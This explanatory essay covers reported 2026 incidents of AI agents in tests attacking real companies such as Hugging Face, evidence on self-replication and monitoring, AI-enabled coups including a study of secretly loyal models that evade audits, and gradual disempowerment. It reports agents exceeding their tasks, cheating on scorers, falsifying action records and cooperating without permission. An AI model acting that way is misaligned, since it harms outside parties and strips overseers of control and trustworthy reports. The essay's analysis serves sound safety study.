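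This explanation fits the beginning of Anthropic's incidents well. A security consultant hired to break into a client's office but given the wrong address will break into the wrong office. That would be a serious mistake, but it wouldn't show that the consultant was a burglar. OpenAI makes a similar point about AISI's tests, in which nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to use the internet for.

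But a consultant who discovered the mistake would leave, and several of these agents didn't. Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after recognising that it was real. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were outside their task and had worked around OpenAI's barriers. AISI found that impossible tasks don't fully explain its incident either, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

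The alternative explanation is that training produces agents that will do almost anything to finish a task. The security expert Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. Developers reward a model when it appears to have solved a problem, so the model also learns to make unsolved problems look solved. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

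OpenAI's account gives a more specific example. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had been in training at a time when agents could reach the internet and leave each other messages, neither of which OpenAI had intended. It may have learned then that such shortcuts work. If so, closing the security gap in training would not have removed the behavior the model had learned from it.

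Poor security explains how the agents reached real companies, but not why they continued after recognising what they were doing, so this behaviour deserves to be called misaligned. It was also goal-directed, since the agents chose their own intermediate aims and changed their plans when something failed, but it did not require superintelligence.

However, there is little sign that the agents had aims beyond their tasks. Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, the agents in the OpenAI tests only rarely seemed to aim to deceive people rather than the automatic scorer. An agent whose only goal is to pass a test has no obvious reason to hide for months afterwards or to kill anyone.

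That is reassuring only while the tasks are short and narrow. A company might tell an agent to run an online business and make as much money as possible, with no end date. Staying in operation, gaining more computing power and avoiding interference would all help it do this. An agent with the habits seen in July could pursue these things without wanting power for its own sake, just as the agents attacked Hugging Face without any grudge against it.

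### How far agents have got

Agents have clearly acted outside their instructions and gained access to real systems, but there is much less evidence of the later steps. In June, an agent created a lasting account with high-level access in software that OpenAI used internally, and agents kept control of that software for more than a week. In AISI's tests, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so an agent's work can continue after its own run has ended.

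But none of these agents made sure it could keep running if its developer shut it down. They ran on their developers' computers, and when many of OpenAI's runs ended around 12 July, including those of the attack's main coordinators, activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. To keep running after a shutdown, an agent would have to copy its trained parameters to another computer, and no Claude model did so in Anthropic's three incidents. This step would be much easier for an agent built on an open-weight model, because its parameters are already available to download.

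An agent might also hide within an AI company and use its computers. METR studied this danger at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It concluded that agents there plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, which are groups of agents running without the company's permission, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. Since then, the Hugging Face attack has occurred and companies have released more capable models.

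AISI has tested the skills an agent would need to copy itself, and the best models' success rate rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. The tests use simplified conditions and cover separate parts of the job, such as renting a server or obtaining a model's parameters, so the success rate isn't the chance that a model could complete the whole job. In an earlier round, in April 2025, models had trouble with cloud companies' identity checks.

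When AISI published the newer results in December 2025, it had seen signs of autonomy only in tightly controlled experiments, and no model had shown harmful behaviour spontaneously (Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*). Models did show such behaviour in the incidents of 2026, but in no public case did a model spontaneously try to set up independent copies of itself.

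The evidence on whether AI agents could fund themselves is limited and mostly reassuring. During its attack, Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number so that it could open an email account. All of them failed, and it then found a free email provider that didn't require a number. An agent that can't raise enough money for a phone number is far from able to finance thousands of copies of itself, although Mythos 5 was improvising during another task and had not set out to make money.

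AI agents may find it easier to steal computing power than to buy it. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents used computing space that a stranger had rented from a cloud company. This helped them reach the internet, but there is no indication that the space was large enough to run another copy of a leading model. Agents could get around this problem by stealing AI access keys, as human criminals already do. The AI company's own computers would then do the work until someone cancelled the key.

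The size of the July attack is also weaker evidence than it appears that agents can multiply on their own. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents itself, and the attackers recruited from among them. The incident shows that copies can find each other and cooperate without permission, but not that they can create and pay for new ones.

The last step would be mass harm, and no incident came close to it. An agent trying to make a biological weapon would still need a person to do the physical work, or a laboratory that accepted its orders without questioning them. It could try to hire or deceive people, as Mythos 5 did with its invented identities, but the maintainer it targeted was not fooled. An attack on infrastructure would not require physical work, but the agent, like a human attacker, would have difficulty causing damage faster than engineers could repair it.

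### Could human defenders always win?

Some evidence suggests that people could defeat an agent that is no cleverer than they are. The package that Mythos 5 published was online for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it. In the AISI incident, a member of the public suspected that the agent's code was malicious and opened it only in a secure environment. AISI stopped its tests within an hour of discovering what had happened. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh of NCSC said the Zero Energy results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

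But defenders often failed to notice or understand what was happening, and even a very clever defender can do the same. AISI's agents began misbehaving on 25 July, three days before anyone discovered it. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test whose agents were using internal software as a message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the test. After another alarm on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised software offline and fixed some of its flaws, then resumed the tests two days later. The attack on Hugging Face began that week. The agents didn't have to outwit anyone, because the people who saw the warnings underestimated the problem.

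The volume of the agents' output makes such mistakes more likely. The agents produced 70,000 messages and files in less than one week. One person reading one a minute would need about 29 working weeks to read them all. A security team can read a sample or search for keywords, but it may miss the few messages that matter.

Defenders therefore depend on AI too, and it has sometimes failed. Wijk and colleagues had to use AI agents for much of their analysis, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic's search of its old tests, which also relied on AI, missed a fourth incident from January. When Hugging Face investigated the attack, commercial models' safety filters couldn't tell its staff from attackers, so it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

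If a defender's monitoring system is a copy of the attacking model, the two may share blind spots, so the monitor could miss what the attacker does. It might also help the attacker, given how readily OpenAI's agents helped each other in July. Using a monitor from another developer reduces both risks but probably doesn't remove them, since companies train their models on similar data and in similar ways.

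If rogue agents did learn to multiply, the outcome would depend on whether they could copy themselves faster than people shut them down. Suppose each agent starts b new copies a day, and defenders shut down a fraction d of all the agents each day. A population that begins with N₀ agents then has, on average,

N = N₀ × e^((b − d)t)

members after t days. Take b = 0.05, which means that each agent earns enough to start one copy every 20 days. If defenders need 30 days on average to find and stop an agent, 100 agents become about 44,000 within a year. If they need 15 days, all 100 agents and their copies have very probably gone by then.

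These rates are invented, and the real ones would change over time. Growth would slow when hardware became scarce, and defenders who caught one agent might learn how to find the rest. The agents might also get better at hiding. But the example shows that people would not necessarily win, because agents of ordinary intelligence could keep spreading if defenders were slow. Defenders who were quick enough could wipe them out without catching every agent at once.

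Governments would still have large advantages over a population of rogue AI agents. They control the police, the electricity supply and access to most large data centres. As a last resort, they could order every data centre to stop running a particular model. That would be easy today, but much harder if hospitals, banks and power companies had come to rely on the same model. Officials who weren't sure how serious the danger was might well wait too long to order a shutdown they knew would hurt people.

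### How the companies responded

After the attack, OpenAI paused new model training for two weeks, increased its monitoring of agents and isolated its test environments more thoroughly, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause only days after Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic also temporarily halted some training because of its own incidents, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

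In September, OpenAI paused the use of tools in training a second time, after another of its research agents got out of a closed environment and contacted an outside AI system. Anthony Aguirre, who heads FLI, had already argued that people would need more than "a unilateral temporary pause" to stay in charge (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)). A pause gives a company time to repair its security, but it doesn't change what the model has learned unless the company also changes the training. A company that pauses alone may also lose customers to rivals that don't.

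OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the worry that existing protections might not contain unauthorised attacks by future models. This was a bigger sacrifice than a short pause, and it kept the public from using a model that did not reliably stay within its instructions. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. It says the new model has stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Those safeguards address dangerous users more directly than an agent that goes beyond a harmless request.

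Better monitoring looks more promising. Companies switch off the safeguards used on their public products when they measure a model's full abilities, and many of the worst incidents happened in those tests. OpenAI says that its public safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face attack, which may be true, but companies will still need a way to monitor agents during tests without blocking the behaviour they want to measure. AISI is now introducing systems that can flag or stop forbidden actions while a test is running.

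For now, monitors can learn a lot from the reasoning that models write down before they act. OpenAI's agents openly discussed their plans to cheat. They tried to falsify the record of their actions, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contain false entries, but they showed no sign of disguising their reasoning. This advantage could disappear if companies trained models to avoid suspicious thoughts, because the models might stop writing them down. OpenAI says it needs ways to check a model's aims that don't rely on its written reasoning.

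Outside evaluators could check whether any of this works. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding independent evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The Hugging Face investigation gives some idea of what they could achieve. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, read agents' unedited reasoning, took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, and published findings embarrassing to the company.

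OpenAI still controlled much of the investigation. It chose the period the investigators examined and could remove confidential information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions without an explanation in the text. They had also agreed not to examine the questions that matter most for judging the risk of a catastrophe: how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's fixes would work, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

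METR wants future investigators to have deep enough access to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Permanent evaluators would have more time than a visiting team and could see warnings as they came in. But OpenAI's staff saw the warning of 27 June and let the test continue. A permanent evaluator would have made a difference that day only if they had the authority to stop the test or could alert someone outside the company who did.

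## Could a small group seize power with human-level AI?

Human-level AI could help a small group seize power, mainly by replacing the people whose refusal can stop such an attempt today. No one is publicly known to have done this yet. The most likely plotters already run a government, an army or a leading AI company, because AI doesn't by itself supply weapons, legal authority or files on citizens. The ban that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for would leave most of the AI they need legal, and some ways of enforcing a ban would give governments more control over AI.

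### Why refusal matters

In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. A deputy head of the intelligence service later testified that he had refused to help a military commander locate politicians for arrest. Many of the soldiers moved slowly, and within three hours 190 members of parliament had reached the chamber and voted to end martial law.

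Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research institute Forethought argue that AI could remove this check by doing their jobs. Much of the paper concerns AI that outperforms human experts, but this argument requires only AI about as good as the people it replaces. Davidson also discusses the paper in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

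A plot that needs fewer people is less likely to be exposed or stopped by its own members. Suppose it needs n people, and each has a 2% chance of exposing it or refusing in a way that stops it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does either is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 2% for 200 people and 67% for 20. In practice their decisions aren't independent, because one officer's refusal encourages others, and this makes a large human staff even riskier for the plotters.

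### AI that obeys one leader

A leader could start by giving AI the routine work of the police, the army and the ministries, which would look like ordinary modernisation. The leader could then make the systems take instructions from his or her own office, regardless of the law or the chain of command, and stop replacing staff who left. By the time the leader gave an unlawful order, few of the people who might have refused it would still be there.

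Suppose a domestic security service has 6,000 desk staff, who work as analysts, translators, lawyers and managers, and 4,000 officers who follow, search and arrest people. The head of state replaces the desk staff with obedient AI agents, then orders the service to map the contacts of opposition politicians and find grounds to detain them before an election.

| Who could refuse | How | After the replacement |
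|---|---|---|
| Analysts and translators | Decline to compile the files | Gone |
| The service's lawyers | Decline to approve the surveillance | Gone |
| Managers | Delay, or demand the order in writing | Gone |
| Engineers who run the AI | Switch it off or warn a journalist | Remains, but there are few of them |
| The AI's supplier | Withdraw the model or make it refuse | Remains, unless the state runs its own copy |
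| Telephone companies and banks | Demand a warrant for their data | Remains, unless the service already has the data |
| Judges | Deny warrants and release detainees | Remains |
| Arresting officers and prison guards | Decline to detain people | Remains |
| Soldiers and the public | Decline to support the government | Remains |

The people who can still refuse get the chance only late in the plan. The analysts would have seen the whole plan months before the election, but an officer sent to arrest one politician sees only one file, perhaps containing a plausible fraud charge. He may not know that his colleagues are arresting 300 others that night.

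This case requires AI that can do office work reliably, which falls short of superintelligence. Replacing the 4,000 field officers as well would require capable robots, but they wouldn't need to be smarter than people.

AI would also let the service watch many more people. Spending ten minutes a day on each of ten million citizens would take about 1.7 million hours a day, the work of 292,000 analysts on a 40-hour week. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989. About 69,000 AI agents working around the clock at human speed could do the same work as the 292,000 analysts. At a hypothetical price of $1 an hour each, they would cost roughly $600 million a year.

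The agents would make mistakes. If they wrongly flagged 1% of those ten million people, about 100,000 innocent citizens would come under suspicion. A police force that answers to the courts could hardly use such a tool, but the errors might not deter a ruler who mainly wants to frighten people.

### What governments have done so far

Some users have already asked AI for help with political surveillance. In October 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of movements by Uyghurs. The request shows interest in such a system, but not that anyone built it.

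The Pentagon and Anthropic have fought over who decides what a model may be used for. Anthropic's contract terms barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The Pentagon insisted on using it for any lawful purpose. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary labelled the company a supply chain risk.

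Courts have split over this. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the label was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In September, a federal appeals court decided 2–1 that a different law allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude, as Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the legal test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

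The dispute shows that a government can punish an AI company for limiting how the state uses its model, but it isn't evidence that officials were planning mass surveillance, let alone a coup. An army has ordinary reasons not to let a contractor veto its operations. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the Pentagon feared loss of life if Claude refused to cooperate during active operations, and that the court found this fear reasonable.

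There is much less evidence that machines can replace soldiers. In July 2025, a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots. People operated those machines from a distance, which kept soldiers out of danger, but the operators could still have refused. Armies and police forces made up mostly of obedient machines are still a projection.

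### Hidden loyalties

Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them. The model would behave normally in tests, and governments, banks and armies would adopt it. It would help that person only when the right opportunity came. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots that pass security tests and later carry out a coup. A company executive who holds no public office could secretly train such a model, and might need only a few cooperative engineers, or fewer if AI did most of the training work.

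Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a simple version of a secretly loyal AI. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, to favour one politician. If a user with extreme views was considering an act that would help the politician, such as sabotage or political violence, the model was meant to encourage it. Otherwise, it was meant to behave like an ordinary assistant.

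The training worked in about 70% of suitable test conversations. When a different politician stood to gain, the models gave the same encouragement in at most 1% of conversations. Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of exposing the loyalty through conversation, such as asking about it directly or writing the start of the model's answer. None of the 150 attempts on each model succeeded if the auditor didn't know which politician the model favoured, even if the auditor knew what sort of conversation triggered the loyalty.

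Knowing the politician's name helped somewhat, with direct questions exposing the loyalty in the three main models in 10 to 17% of attempts. An auditor could therefore check likely beneficiaries one by one, starting with the company's chief executive and the head of government. But this may not work against a more careful attacker who uses fewer harmful examples. When these made up only about 3% of the training data, the loyalty still appeared in more than half of suitable conversations, and all 150 attempts to expose it failed, even with the name.

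Checking the training data was more effective. An AI monitor that read samples of the data could pick out harmful examples, though less precisely when they were rare. This helps only if the auditor receives the data the company actually used, and an executive who had planted the loyalty would have a strong reason to hand over a copy with the harmful examples removed.

Lamerton and Roger have shown that a crude hidden loyalty is possible in small models and hard to detect by talking to them. A loyal model that could recognise a chance to help its master and plan for months without giving itself away would need far greater general ability, probably about that of a capable human conspirator. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such a model. Auditors may also do better with tools that examine a model's internal workings. Such tools uncovered hidden aims in an earlier experiment that Lamerton and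 Roger cite.

### Exclusive access

A group could also gain power by having much better AI than everyone else. It could use the AI to break into rivals' computers, design weapons, plan its moves and persuade the public. This route needs the most capable AI of those Davidson and colleagues describe, because they have in mind skills beyond those of the best human experts. But such a system could still be legal under the Statement if it was weak at other work. Many copies of a human-level system might be enough against a small or badly organised state.

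Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a mild form of exclusive access. It gives defenders a head start, but the same kind of restriction could let a handful of people use a model against everyone else.

How long an advantage lasts matters as well as its size. In hacking, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. An agent that worked around the clock at five times human speed would do about seven to twelve years of one person's work in that time. The real lead is longer, because companies use their models internally before releasing them. Still, no company is known to have used such a lead to gain political control, and a few months' advantage in software may be of little use against an army.

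Plotters who rely on AI would also have to trust it not to seize power itself. According to a comment on the forum post *AI-enabled coups*, such a coup attempt would make it very easy for misaligned AI to do so, since few people would be left to control it. That risk ought to deter a careful plotter, but a president facing prison after an election might accept it.

### Could the rest of society stop them?

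Institutions can respond to a threat before it succeeds. Dean Ball argues in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* that people overstate AI's dangers when they imagine society staying the same while the technology arrives. American politics offers some support for his view. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress that month and that lawmakers have promised inquiries into AI companies and surveillance.

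The courts may still side with Anthropic. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government asked the full appeals court on 18 November not to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

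But these checks depend on officials obeying them. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* points out that Congress cannot itself enforce its laws against a disobedient executive and must use funding, oversight or impeachment. Cutting off funding works partly because soldiers and officials stop turning up if nobody pays them. A leader with a cheap AI workforce would need less money and could defy Congress longer.

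The opposition would have AI too. It could use models to trace corruption, organise protests or check official claims, and open-weight models would remain available if companies cut it off. But access to the same models would not make the sides equal, because the government also has the tax records, the police cameras and the legal power to seize a data centre. The opposition's access to AI is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that a company executive or a general could seize power than to doubt that a sitting head of government could.

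The best remaining safeguard is that physical force, for now, requires large numbers of people to make arrests, guard prisons and control the streets. A leader who had replaced every analyst with AI would still need thousands of willing officers to detain 100,000 suspects. AI could reduce the number of officers needed by identifying the few hundred organisers who matter most, so the safeguard is weaker against a ruler who wants to win a rigged election than against one who has to suppress a mass uprising.

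### Would a ban make this worse?

Ball thinks enforcing a superintelligence ban could itself concentrate power. If researchers can test the safety of superintelligence only by building large parts of it, a ban would leave that work to a sanctioned group, which he describes as a monopoly or perhaps "a global governmental cartel". Governments also have armies and police, and Ball calls having such a group do the work "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", according to Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*.

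More broadly, Ball fears that a small group could control the most important technology, with a protected middle class beneath it and a large underclass that has little practical power. He believes many regulatory systems, including licensing, would make this more likely. He doesn't fully trust private power either. Wiblin's summary of an interview with him mentions his worry about "power imbalances" if AI companies become worth $50 trillion.

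Max Tegmark, the president of FLI, replies that a government can set safety standards without building anything itself. Companies would have to show independent experts that their systems were acceptably safe, as drug makers do with new medicines. Others in the online argument that thezvi summarises similarly noted that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. For example, many countries forbid human cloning and don't need a state cloning laboratory to enforce the ban.

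Tegmark's answer addresses a monopoly on building AI, but it leaves the government with a veto. Judge Lin's ruling suggests that officials could abuse that veto, since she found that they had used a security power to punish a company for its speech. They did so without a superintelligence ban, so avoiding a ban would not remove the danger. The danger depends more on whether courts can quickly overturn the regulator's decisions and whether the government must obey the same limits as everyone else than on whether there is a ban.

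MIRI's draft agreement would forbid both governments and companies from building superintelligence, so it would not create the monopoly Ball describes at the start. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement carries an authoritarian risk, and they suggest limiting it through multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency. But they list a "globally-monitored AI development project" among the possible conditions for ending the halt. The cartel Ball describes could appear at that point, when the members of the agreement's council decide who may proceed.

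The agreement could also preserve the current distribution of power. The companies that own the best closed models could keep running them, while a newcomer could not legally use more than 10²⁴ operations to train an equal model from scratch. Open-weight developers, who now catch up within months, would largely have to stop. On the other hand, the halt would prevent any group from pulling much further ahead, which would reduce the danger of a sudden, overwhelming lead.

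### Rules aimed at power itself

*Military and police AI.* Congress is considering limits on military AI. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July 2026 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision to keep human authority over lethal force. The Senate's defence bill then stalled in a dispute over the war with Iran.

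Such a provision would help more against accidents than against coups, because one loyal officer approving every strike would satisfy a requirement for human authority. To preserve the check that existed in Seoul, a law would need to require that several officials in separate chains of command approve the use of force at home, and that records of AI instructions be kept where the executive can't delete them. It would also need to cover surveillance. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation complains in Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Congress has left Americans reliant on "the whims of private companies" for protection from it.

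Soldiers already have to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and a law could require the same of AI that does their work. This would restore some of the check on a leader's power that is lost when AI replaces soldiers. But copies of one model don't decide independently, so the whole workforce may refuse an unlawful order, or may obey it if someone finds a wording that gets past the model. A leader could also divide the task into harmless-looking parts, such as matching names to addresses, or retrain the model to obey if the state holds its parameters.

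The September ruling makes a voluntary version harder in America, because the Pentagon can treat a model's built-in restrictions as a reason to exclude it. Congress could change that by writing the duty into law. A short list of forbidden acts, such as detaining legislators or blocking a vote, would be easier to defend than a general instruction to judge what is legal, since a model that wrongly refused in combat could get people killed.

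Companies and governments that audit a model for hidden loyalties should not rely on conversations with the finished model, given what Lamerton and Roger found. Auditors need the training data, records of who changed it, and a way to confirm that the model in use was trained on it. They also need to be independent of the company's executives and of the government buying the model, because the model could be secretly loyal to either. These audits would not help against a model that openly serves one leader.

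*Shared access.* Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to share their most capable systems with several parties instead of one. Courts, legislators and independent auditors could then examine the executive's actions with AI as capable as its own. Companies can do this without releasing the models' parameters. Releasing them would also help attackers who want biological or cyber weapons. But a government that controls the data centres could cut off the other users during a crisis, so those users would need computing power that the government can't easily seize.

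*Competition law.* Regulators can block mergers that would leave one company in control of advanced AI, but lawsuits against existing monopolies are slow. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020 and got a ruling on remedies in September 2025. Having several suppliers also makes it harder for one executive to plant a hidden loyalty in every AI system. It is less useful against a head of government, who can drop a supplier that objects and buy from one that doesn't.

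## Could people gradually lose influence without any superintelligence?

People could lose influence to AI that is no smarter than they are if it does their work for less money. Companies and governments would then need ordinary people less and might treat them worse, even if nobody planned this and every AI system followed its instructions. It is much less certain that this could go far enough to become an existential catastrophe. The effects seen so far are a long way from disempowerment. AI may have made it harder for some young Americans to get a first job, and it has beaten expert human persuaders in text conversations.

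### Why institutions look after people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the economy, culture and the state have served people fairly well partly because none of them could run without people. People steer these systems on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott companies. They also steer them without trying, because employers need workers, ideas need people to spread them, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did the work, a strike would no longer stop production, and employers would have less reason to care whether people were healthy or educated.

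Companies make what ordinary people want because ordinary people have wages to spend. Workers' pay has made up about 60% of America's national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI did most of the work, most income would go to whoever owned the AI, and companies would increasingly produce for those owners or for each other. In the milder version, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments but no longer decide what the economy produces. In the worse one, automated companies outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

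Kulveit and colleagues apply evolutionary theory to culture. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and an ideology that ruined its followers usually died out when their community failed. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas could keep a harmful ideology going even if few humans believed it. A mostly harmless early example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became training data for later models. Other companies' models could then reproduce the persona after a few lines of prompting.

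Governments need people to pay taxes, enforce the law and fight. A leader could use AI to get rid of officials who might refuse an order, but a government could also remove them without any plot, by automating its tax offices, police and courts to save money. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI could draft laws so complicated that citizens would need AI to understand them.

### How the losses could add up

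Voters might fail to step in if the economy stopped serving them, because companies that had grown rich by replacing people with AI could use their money to influence voters and governments, as tobacco companies did for decades. If the state supported everyone who had lost their job to AI, that would replace their lost income but could further weaken their influence, because they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

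People can gradually lose influence without any AI rebelling. For example, a freight company's rivals might replace their route planners with AI. The company's manager would rather keep her planners, but her costs are now higher than her rivals' and she is losing customers, so she switches to AI too. Planners everywhere lose their income and bargaining power, even though the AI does what she asks and she acts sensibly.

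The AI also doesn't have to be better than the planners. If it does equally good work for $10,000 a year, no employer has much reason to pay a person more than that. Plumbers and nurses would be safer, because automating their physical work would require capable robots. Without such robots, human-level AI could therefore greatly reduce workers' share of income but probably wouldn't bring it close to zero.

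Kulveit and colleagues' darkest scenarios assume much more than human-level AI. In them, people can no longer understand markets or culture, and machines outcompete people at almost everything. Large numbers of fast copies of a human-level AI might produce some of these conditions, but the argument is weaker for AI that only matches people than for AI that far exceeds them.

### States that don't need their workers

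*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future government funded by AI to one funded by oil. Most governments build schools and roads partly because productive citizens pay more tax. A government funded by oil has less reason to do so, and many oil-rich countries have poor and badly governed populations, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken the incentive to invest in citizens in the same way, and more strongly, because AI could also replace the people an oil-funded government still needs to run its wells, army and ministries.

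A government could become richer and less dependent on its workers at the same time. In an invented example, a government taxes labour income at 30% and capital income, such as profits and rents, at 20%. AI then doubles the country's total income but cuts labour's share from 60% to 20%.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 200 |
| Income from labour | 60 | 40 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 160 |
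| Tax on labour (30%) | 18 | 12 |
| Tax on capital (20%) | 8 | 32 |
| Total tax revenue | 26 | 44 |
| Labour's share of revenue | 69% | 27% |

Before AI, a general strike would have threatened more than two thirds of the government's revenue, but now it would threaten about a quarter, or less if AI can do the strikers' jobs.

Workers' income after tax has fallen from 42 to 28. The government could make up the missing 14 from its 18 of extra revenue and have 4 left over, but it now has less to lose if it doesn't look after its workers.

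Oil states show that governments respond to this situation very differently. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. One explanation is that some autocrats spend on their people because they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine think AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that fear.

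Norway gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a public fund. It was already a stable democracy with a competent civil service when it found the oil. Research that Drago and Laine cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. That is encouraging for today's democracies, but Norway still needed its teachers, officials and soldiers after it found oil, and a country with human-level AI might not.

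### What has happened to jobs

The most prominent evidence that AI is already replacing workers comes from American payroll records. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% in July 2025. The paper finds no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

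The 19% figure is the gap between two groups of young workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed group and grew by about 10% in the less exposed one, and 0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81. It doesn't mean that AI has destroyed a fifth of the exposed group's jobs. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Drago and Laine had predicted that companies would begin this way, because a hiring freeze is easier than firing people.

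Remote work could explain much of the same pattern. Many jobs that AI can do can also be done from home, and employers may be reluctant to hire beginners they can't train in person. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in America, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they estimated both effects together, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and often became statistically indistinguishable from zero. Federal Reserve researchers estimate that remote work could account for as much as 64% of the rise in American youth unemployment since the pandemic, according to Fortune (2026).

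The timing also fits the AI explanation poorly. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB that the fall in junior hiring seems to have started about six months before ChatGPT's release. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen for young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap they found persists after they control for remote work and interest rates, and that it is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. But they say the gap shrinks when they account for education and is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys, and that some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used. They don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank says the evidence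 does not yet allow it to blame AI or remote work specifically.

Overall unemployment has not spiked. In March 2026 it was 5.6% among recent American graduates and 4.2% in the general population, according to Fortune.

Most companies have barely started using AI, so these numbers may be a poor guide to its eventual effect. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* notes that 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they used AI. By August 2026 the figure was 22%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, though the Census Bureau had changed its question in between. A firm that uses a chatbot to write advertisements can count as much in such a survey as one that has automated its accounts department.

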